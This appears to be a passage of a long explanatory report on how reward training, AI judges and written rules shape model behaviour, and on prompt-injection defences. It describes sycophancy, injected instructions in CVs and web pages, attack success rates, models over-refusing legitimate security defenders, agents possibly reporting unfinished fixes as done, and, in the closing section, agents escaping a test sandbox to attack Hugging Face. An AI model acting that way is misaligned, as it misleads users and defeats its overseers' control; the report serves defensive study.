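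With a weaker penalty, the average reward can be misleading. Suppose correcting answers all score 1, while nine in ten endorsing answers score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 3. Corrections score higher on average, so a developer who compared only averages would expect training to reduce endorsement. With β = 2 it does, lowering the endorsement rate from 20% to 17%, but with β = 0.5 it raises the rate to 58%, because the exponential gives the charming answers so much weight.

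Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, endorsing answers earn a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them over corrections is positive, so a simple majority is not enough. If raters chose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds would be about −0.1, and corrections would earn a slightly higher average reward.

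The researchers tested how often real reward models favour endorsement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The answers came from a model instructed to endorse or correct, so the percentage may differ for answers given without such instructions. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the optimal policy, which real training only approximates.

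The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the endorsement rate at 20%. The developer would need a reliable way to detect such answers during training, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers derived this correction but did not test it, and it only prevents training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start.

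### One badly weighted signal?

On a more reassuring reading, OpenAI gave one signal too much weight, noticed within days and restored the earlier model. The software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second post to a good report on a service outage. The mistake did seem correctable, since OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more likely to challenge delusional thinking.

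Evidence from training data also suggests that human labels do not inevitably produce sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, measured whether the answers people preferred agreed with the user more than the alternatives did.

| Dataset | More agreeable answer preferred, minus less agreeable answer preferred | Same difference for false moral or interpersonal claims |
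|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference came from cases in which the user was right. On false moral claims, however, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Arena's votes resemble ChatGPT's ratings more closely because they come from ordinary users, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the contrast can't be attributed to the raters alone.

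Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, the models were on average about as sycophantic after learning from example answers as they were at the end of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later rise, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came when one model trained on tasks with checkable answers. But larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so human preferences may have entered the smaller models indirectly. OpenAI also used live user ratings as a reward, and none of these three models was trained that way.

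These results make the reassuring interpretation more plausible as an explanation of why GPT-4o became so sycophantic, but it explains less about the rest of the episode. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Reversing the April update therefore returned users to a model that was still too sycophantic, though less so. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

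OpenAI withdrew the update quickly partly because the flattery was obvious. Vocal users complained at once about being called geniuses, but a programmer who is told that a weak filter is sound has no reason to complain and may give the answer a thumbs-up.

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure to win users' approval after it withdrew the update. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

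### Sycophancy in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with 3,298 messages designed to draw out undue agreement. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. An AI grader made these judgments. It matched human verdicts on about 92% of the examples used to check it, so small differences between the best models are hard to interpret.

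The models agreed more often with users who sounded closed to disagreement, who were also the least likely to check the answer. The average rate was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for users who sounded open to disagreement.

Every model became more sycophantic when the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. The rate of sycophancy rose by an average of 6.97 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had little effect. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. The Meta experiment used invented users and messages written to provoke agreement, so its rates are not estimates of how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

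The 14 models did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended the card's alignment section to state that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A security team can test for sycophancy without access to the reward signals. It can write false claims like those its users make, such as the programmer's claim about the filter, and count how often the model corrects them. The test should use the same profiles and memory as the finished product, because a model that corrects a false claim without that information may agree with it when the information is present. The test should also include true claims, because otherwise a model that contradicted every claim would get a perfect score.

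## Replacing human raters with AI judges and written rules

OpenAI's sycophantic update gave people's ratings more influence over training, but since 2022 developers have found ways to train with fewer human judgments. They write rules for AI models to apply when comparing answers, and use automatic checks on tasks with a right answer. If raters now do little of the judging, their mistakes may no longer matter much.

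### What people still do

Human labels are still in use. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic uses workers from outside platforms for preference selection (choosing between answers), safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning and states that Anthropic may train on a chat if the user pressed a thumbs button, sent feedback or otherwise allowed it.

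Neither the summary nor the card's section on crowd workers gives the number of labels people supplied or how much they counted towards the reward. Some of the preference data may also come from AI models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful change in the training section of a later Anthropic card. OpenAI's 2025 account of its training listed user ratings as one of several reward signals. Outsiders can therefore confirm that people still label answers for leading models, but can't tell how much of the reward those labels supply.

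### Constitutional training

In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which replaces many human labels with a list of written principles, the constitution, and a model that applies them. The training has two phases:

1. The model answers a provocative request, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model writes two answers to each request, and an AI judge picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer fits a reward model to these choices and trains the policy against it.

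Researchers call the second phase reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It differs from RLHF only in where the labels come from, so the policy can still over-optimise against the reward model. The original version kept human raters for helpfulness and used the AI judge only for harmlessness.

The judge's instructions leave a lot to interpretation. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticise a 2022 prompt in which Anthropic asked the judge which answer was less harmful and told it to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". They object that these virtues can conflict, and that Anthropic gave no argument that answers with these qualities do less harm. They add that when both answers are harmful, the less harmful one still does harm.

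Both answers to the programmer's question about injection attacks could be polite and friendly, so this prompt gives the AI judge little reason to prefer parameterised queries to the home-made filter. The judge's choice would depend on what it had already learned about security. This criticism applies to one early prompt. Anthropic now trains its models towards a constitution that describes Claude's intended values.

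### Rules, rubrics and automatic checks

Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI described in 2024, divide a broad judgment into small yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer refuses the request or lectures the user. A rubric does the same for a particular task. A judge model estimates the probability *g* that each statement is true of an answer, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, g_i(x,y)$$

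Suppose a rubric for the programmer's question gives three points for recommending parameterised queries and one point for sample code. Answer A earns 3 and answer B, with its filter and its page of code, earns 1. If the person who wrote the rubric had thought filtering was the right fix and given the three points for removing dangerous characters instead, A would earn 0 and B would earn 4, and a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would always reward the wrong answer.

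OpenAI's deliberative alignment, also from 2024, teaches the rules to the policy itself. It applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and works as follows:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy. It writes out how the policy applies, then answers.
2. A judge model that can also read the policy scores these examples, and the developer keeps the good ones.
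3. The developer trains the model on them with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the rules.
4. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the policy without seeing the reasoning that led to them.

This procedure does not require raters to write or compare safety answers. People still write the policy, and a model's interpretation of it determines the reward.

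Mathematics and programming tasks often need no judge. A program compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and rewards only success, so a confident tone makes no difference. But the reward is only as good as the tests, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed. The flawed "/safedir" function would earn full reward unless the tests included a folder with a similar name.

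Most requests have no such check. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that developers still need reward models because simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. Their project combined human and AI labels on a very large scale.

### How Skywork divided the labelling

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained prompts or answers written by language models. The original labels were poor, and in an early trial, training on 12 million extra unchecked comparisons brought almost no improvement.

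In the first stage, language models recorded each pair's type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what a good answer should contain, and a guideline for choosing. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then verified some of the pairs, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. They had to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other points, but had to make the final judgment themselves.

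The researchers used the reward model's mistakes to decide which pairs to label next. In each of eight rounds, they trained a reward model and tested it on the human-verified pairs. For each of these pairs, they fetched up to *k* similar ones from the unchecked pool:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the reward model gave the human choice, and the brackets mean rounding up. For each pair that the reward model got wrong, the researchers retrieved eight similar ones. For a pair that it got right, they retrieved four if *p* was 0.6 and one if *p* was 0.9. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-verified pairs in their prompts as examples. The researchers combined repeated votes from each model.

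The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and used no human labelling. The researchers checked the existing labels with the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified pairs. Where the best reward model disagreed with a label, language models judged the pair afresh. This left 26 million pairs for training. For an experimental model, the researchers also used pairs from the discarded 14 million, with the labels reversed.

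People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The number may be much lower, since 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for nine months comes to about 100,000. The final dataset therefore contained at least 50 pairs for every one that a person had fully verified, and perhaps more than 250.

### What curation gained

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters. It averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion. Its lead was larger when the worse answer had the more attractive style. In those cases it chose correctly 86.5% of the time, against 54.0% for the older model. A reward model that fails this test is likely to give the programmer's answer B the higher score. On one benchmark's safety questions, the new model scored 96.7%, about the same as an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model.

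To find out how much people had contributed, the researchers repeated the first stage without human guidance, using an early version of the data.

| Treatment of the labels | Average score after one round | Average score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone, with rejected labels reversed | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 74.0 | 79.0 |
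| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels reversed | 77.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing the rejected labels added four points with human guidance but almost nothing without it. The AI-only filter evidently did not separate wrong labels from right ones well enough for the reversals to help. These results weaken the claim that AI judges have made human labels unnecessary, at least for the models that Skywork could afford to use. Liu and colleagues did not test fully automatic labelling at large scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time.

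However, people contributed little without help, and the valuable labels came from those who had both tools and a guideline. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. They raised it by 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written descriptions, and by 3.2 when they had search engines and language models as well. Even before any human checking, the three datasets in this comparison produced scores up to 0.6 points apart, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance.

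The benchmark scores warrant some caution because AI models or automatic methods produced most of the labels. Liu and colleagues therefore also checked their reward model against people's choices on a private test set. It agreed with those choices 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

They also noticed that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues, such as the format of the text. Suppose half the annotators want a full explanation of the router flaw and the other half want only a link to the update, so their preferences about content cancel out. If the chosen answers happen to contain slightly more bullet points, only format still predicts the label. Writing down the intended preference for each pair helped avoid this. The researchers left the finding out of their main results because they had not studied it enough, and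 they give no measurements.

Much of Skywork's data avoids disagreement because the annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective, according to the AI-written descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that their guidelines may not capture minority preferences. A reward model trained this way could still give a clear score to an answer that psychiatrists would disagree about.

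### Repeatable judges and shared errors

Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the original ones.

| Who chose the better answer | Agreement on objective preferences | Agreement on subjective preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
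| Language models and people, with similar human-verified examples | 93% | 84% |

The models alone matched the original labels less often than unaided people did, especially on subjective questions. The best method reached 93%, but the comparison favours it because annotators had used language models to help produce the original labels, and the examples in the last row came from the same collection as the answer key. The figures measure how well each method reproduces Skywork's labelling standard, not whether that standard is right.

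An AI judge can also be more consistent than people and more accurate on average, yet do worse on the questions that matter to a security team. Suppose 5% of comparisons concern security, and a judge always wrongly prefers the home-made filter on these but gets every other comparison right. It is consistent and 95% accurate overall. Suppose also that human raters each get 70% of the security comparisons right and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of five raters would then be right on 84% of them. The judge would still get all of them wrong if the developer asked it repeatedly, because it gives the same answer each time.

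Developers usually validate a judge against human labels, which can reintroduce the raters' errors. If raters prefer the filter 60% of the time, a judge that always chooses the filter agrees with them on 60% of these comparisons, while one that always chooses parameterised queries agrees on 40%, so the worse judge would score higher. Validating against answers that engineers have checked by attacking them would be more reliable.

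In a process like Skywork's, an error that annotators share could spread beyond their own labels. If they preferred the filter to parameterised queries, their choices would appear as examples in the judges' prompts and train the reward model that checks the public labels. That reward model would tend to reject labels that favoured parameterised queries, and reversing those labels would make correct ones wrong. The required code check might not prevent this, because the filter runs without errors on ordinary input.

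Liu and colleagues had people check a random sample of the second stage's decisions. The checkers agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. When two older reward models made the decisions, the figures were 71% and 60%. Human guidance therefore made the automatic filter much more accurate by the checkers' standards, but the checkers could not have detected errors they shared with the annotators.

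AI models now do much of the testing after training as well. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post about an earlier Anthropic system card, thezvi named the increasing automation of evaluation as a concern. If a developer uses similar models to reward and to test a policy, both may miss the same fault. A model can also score well against written values and still be factually unreliable. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution in an automated audit. But the company also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model made up facts slightly more often than its predecessor, although it was more accurate overall.

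### The case for written rules

Developers have good reasons to prefer rules and AI judges, including cost and expertise. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that ranking answers with a language model costs a tenth as much as hiring people. Liu and colleagues found language models more reliable than their annotators on many mathematics and coding questions, since no annotator is an expert in all of them. For some specialised comparisons, they considered a model with search tools the only practical alternative to paying experts.

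Rules also make standards easier to see and change. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores left their dispute about disclaimers unresolved, but a developer who writes a rule has to decide whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. If that decision turns out wrong, the developer can change the rule and have the AI judge relabel the data without hiring a new panel.

Readers can also dispute a written rule. Claude's constitution contains hard constraints that the model must follow even when it views them as unethical. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticise this rule. People may disagree about whether a fixed limit should override a model's judgment, but they can see which choice Anthropic made much more easily than they could find a preference hidden in a million labels.

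Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues reply that such rules still reflect the values of the people who build the models, mostly in a few wealthy countries. They also describe the training as ethically opaque. The public rarely learns who supplied the labels, companies keep changing their models, and some contractors may secretly hand their work to a language model, which would put AI choices into the training data as human ones. Publishing a constitution partly answers this criticism because outsiders can read the intended standard. They still cannot see how the AI judge applied it to particular questions, or how much its verdicts counted relative to other rewards.

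The researchers also argue that AI-written critiques are not real ethical reasoning, because language models cannot reason. That claim is disputed, but developers can use a judge without settling it, because they can test its verdicts on security questions regardless of how it reached them. The objection is stronger when an auditor relies on the judge's explanation, which may not describe how it reached its verdict.

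Instead of general-purpose models, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues recommend smaller ones with limited purposes, whose requirements engineers can specify and check in the setting where people will use them. This would sacrifice much of what makes chatbots useful, but a narrow purpose makes rules easier to write. For example, "The payroll assistant never changes an employee's bank details" leaves far less to interpretation than "choose the less harmful answer".

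## The UK cyber agency's advice on prompt injection

A developer can implement a rule such as "The payroll assistant never changes an employee's bank details" by training the model to follow it, or by making the payroll software reject any such change that the assistant requests. The choice matters most when someone is trying to make the assistant break the rule. In prompt injection, a model reads a document, email or web page and treats some of the text in it as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. The applicant needs no access to the system, because the recruiter gives the CV to the model.

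The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, warns that many web security specialists think of prompt injection as a version of SQL injection, the database attack in the programmer's question. He considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be fixed completely, but prompt injection may never be.

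### Commands and data in a single sequence

Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and data differently. A language model has no such division. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens (words and parts of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next.

Developers can screen text for suspicious content, mark which parts of a prompt are data, or train the model to prioritise its instructions over that data. David C describes all three as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction built in. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the CV, but nothing in the model rules it out.

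He cautiously calls it "very possible" that nobody will ever prevent these attacks completely. His argument is about guarantees and does not predict how often a well-trained model will fail. People can be misled in similar ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service employee whom some callers will try to deceive. Employers train such staff but also cap the refunds each employee can give.

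### An "inherently confusable deputy"

In security, a "confused deputy" is a trusted program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, includes an example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

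David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks nobody can remove its weakness to prompt injection, whereas programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. He advises organisations to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what they can achieve. In his view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

The main protection is therefore to restrict the tools. David C recommends that while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person has. The rule came out of an online discussion between the software developer Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the payroll assistant reads a stranger's email, for example, it should not be able to open anyone's salary record. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* describes this as least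 privilege, the long-standing principle of giving a program only the access it needs.

David C wants deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies a fixed rule whatever the model has read. If the payroll system gives the assistant no function for editing bank details, no email can make it edit them. But the rule has to cover the right actions. An assistant that can't edit bank details but can email anyone could still send out the salary list.

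He is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and the programmer's home-made filter has the same flaw. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He advises teams to log what the model reads, writes and does, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts to use a tool may give early warning.

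David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The agencies behind the 2026 guidance are stricter, advising organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. A payroll assistant would probably not qualify, since salaries and bank details are sensitive. DIGIT quotes the NCSC as warning that an agent is not ready if its operator cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

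The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency recommended human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing, which isolates an agent from other systems. Formal guidance was still in preparation.

These limits make an assistant less useful, since one that loses its privileges whenever it reads a web page can't do much with what it finds there. OpenAI's browser agent can click and type almost anywhere its user can, and the company states in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. It still advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, which is a limit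 outside the model.

### How this adds to rater error

David C's argument would hold even if every preference label were correct, because the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV would still reach the model as one sequence. RLHF would make the model less likely to obey the CV, but not certain to ignore it, because the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential, which is never zero. Suppose the starting model obeys the line in the CV half the time, and correct labels give obedient answers a reward 3 points lower. With a KL penalty β of 0.5, the trained model still obeys 0.25% of the time.

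Rater error can raise this figure. Suppose raters overlook injected instructions that read like routine office business, so the trained model obeys those 20% of the time. If 5% of the injections in a test are of this kind, the measured failure rate is about 1.2%, but an attacker who discovers the weakness can use only this kind and succeed 20% of the time. Correcting the labels would bring the 20% down to 0.25%. To reach zero, the organisation would have to remove the tool the attacker wants the model to use.

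Separating commands from data would not correct the raters' mistakes either. Even with no attacker involved, a model that never confused the two would still recommend the home-made filter if its raters had preferred it.

Evaluating defenses against prompt injection may depend less on human raters than evaluating security advice does, because a program can often check whether an attack worked. In Anthropic's browser tests, software checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

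### Why a low failure rate is not a boundary

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An attacker who tries 100 times will probably get past a model that resists 99% of attacks. To keep the chance of any attack succeeding in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the model would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. A correctly written parameterised query, by contrast, blocks SQL injection no matter how many times an attacker tries.

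The formula can overstate the danger because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The difference is probably because almost all attacks failed on some tasks but succeeded easily on others.

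That unevenness can help an attacker who knows which tasks are weak and can ignore the rest. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 in 8,000. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have been breached at least once. Only 13 were, and within those 13 about 1.7% of attempts succeeded, three times the overall rate.

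Attackers can also make many attempts without returning to the same target. Anthropic points out that one malicious web page can affect any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read a page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, about 20 will do so.

### What developers measured in 2026

Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 alongside those for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The extra safeguards in the last column inspect what the model reads. In the browser test, they also include a second check that blocks dangerous actions.

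| Test, with the models' extended reasoning on | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from a public competition, success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, share of attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Coding, scenarios breached in 200 attempts each | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer's screen, share of attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
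| Controlling a computer's screen, scenarios breached in 200 attempts each | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, share of attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browsing, scenarios breached in 10 attempts each | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The improvement from one model to the next is large. The browser test's result of no breaches in 129 scenarios is also encouraging, though the true breach rate on scenarios of the same kind could still be about 2%. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security, so it uses attackers that adapt. Its coding and screen-control attackers trained on the test scenarios themselves, which real attackers usually can't do. Real attackers also risk detection if they keep trying.

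The success rate of prompt injection against a model varies by product, so a security team needs the figure for a setting like its own. Against Claude Mythos 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in the coding test and 29.7% in the browser test. For the earlier Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in a coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer's screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, which fell to 57.1% with safeguards.

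OpenAI reported in September that its models' resistance to instructions injected through outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. That cut the failure rate 18-fold, to 0.21%, but an attacker making 100 independent attempts would still have a 19% chance of at least one success. OpenAI measured this with GPT-Red, the automated attack system it also uses in training, so an outside test is more informative. The security company Gray Swan found that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

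Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different Gray Swan tests and are not comparable. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's used 1,130, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on OpenAI's and 20.0% on Anthropic's. Gray Swan has since started an independent tracker that puts many models through the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. A team that hosts an open model itself may have no developer safeguards, so the limits the team sets itself matter even more.

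### Training as one useful layer

Both companies credit training with much of this progress. In OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company reports that its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, so it needed stronger attackers to find remaining weaknesses. Its work on the Atlas browser shows how such training proceeds:

1. An attacking model proposes a piece of malicious content.
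2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the content and tries again, and reinforcement learning rewards it for attacks that succeed.
4. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the successful attacks, and uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

OpenAI expects this cycle to make attacks harder and more expensive, but considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It reached that view two weeks after the NCSC published its advice. The two disagree more about how much access to give an agent in the meantime than about what training can guarantee.

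Training against more attacks does not always make a model harder to hijack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools against a small model, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. On 40 difficult tasks, the most successful of three new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection 19 times and the other model 11 times. That gap could be chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three setups.

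The researchers think that each tool mostly reworded a few techniques. Thousands of such attacks add little, much as thousands of labels add little when raters share an error. The researchers therefore built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

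PIPETTE's agent also completed slightly more ordinary tasks after training (64.95%) than before (61.86%). A detection tool that threw out every suspicious document blocked slightly more attacks in one test, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. Training can teach a model to ignore an injected instruction and still use the rest of the document, which such a tool discards.

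Training also helps where outside limits can't. Suppose the recruiter's model has no tools and only scores CVs. A fixed rule that blocks actions such as sending email can't prevent it from scoring a bad CV too highly, because high scores are a normal output. Unless someone rereads the CVs, the main defence is the model's own resistance to instructions hidden in them.

For actions, the layers work best together. According to OpenAI, most of the attempts it knows of to extract private information from ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse, though this leaves out attacks nobody noticed. When an attack gets past the training, a separate mechanism checks whether the model is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. If training stops 99.5% of attacks and the second check stops 99% of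 the rest, one in 20,000 gets through. An attack that defeats both for the same reason would succeed much more often. Later fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, but it doesn't remove a limit in the payroll software.

### When models refuse legitimate defenders

Safety training can also fail by making models refuse too much. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to language models during a US competition to defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

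| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says that counting vague, unusable answers would raise the figure. But according to the paper's method section, the total of 291 refusals already includes vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional, so the share of outright refusals was probably lower. The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, which could have misclassified helpful answers that contained a warning.

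The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to how closely a request resembles harmful content rather than to the person's purpose. The words alone predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole request predicted them well. Some of the gap may therefore come from the tasks in which defenders use those words.

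The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the claim from the requests that mentioned it, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. As in the prompt injection problem the NCSC describes, a claim of authority reaches the model as text that anyone can type. Campbell recommends that systems treat authorisation as a separate signal, which an organisation could supply from its login records.

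The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, and newer models may do much better. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, Claude Opus 5 completed 99.82% of harmless and dual-use security tasks (those that could serve attack or defence) and refused 89.00% of malicious ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious tasks, 92.37%, but completed only 91.55% of the harmless and dual-use ones. OpenAI has trained Astra to apply a stricter standard to users the company flags as potentially high-risk. This approach uses information from outside the request, but a defender flagged by mistake would lose help on a wider range of work.

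When a model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it or find another tool. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defender might instead leave a system exposed and report the job as finished. Before relying on a model, a security team can test for this by giving the model requests from past incidents and checking that it actually made each fix on a test system.

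## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and its proposal for safety cases

An AI agent can fail by refusing legitimate work or by carrying on after it has gone beyond its task. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. Without being told to, agents running on those models broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

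### Agents that noted the limit and went on

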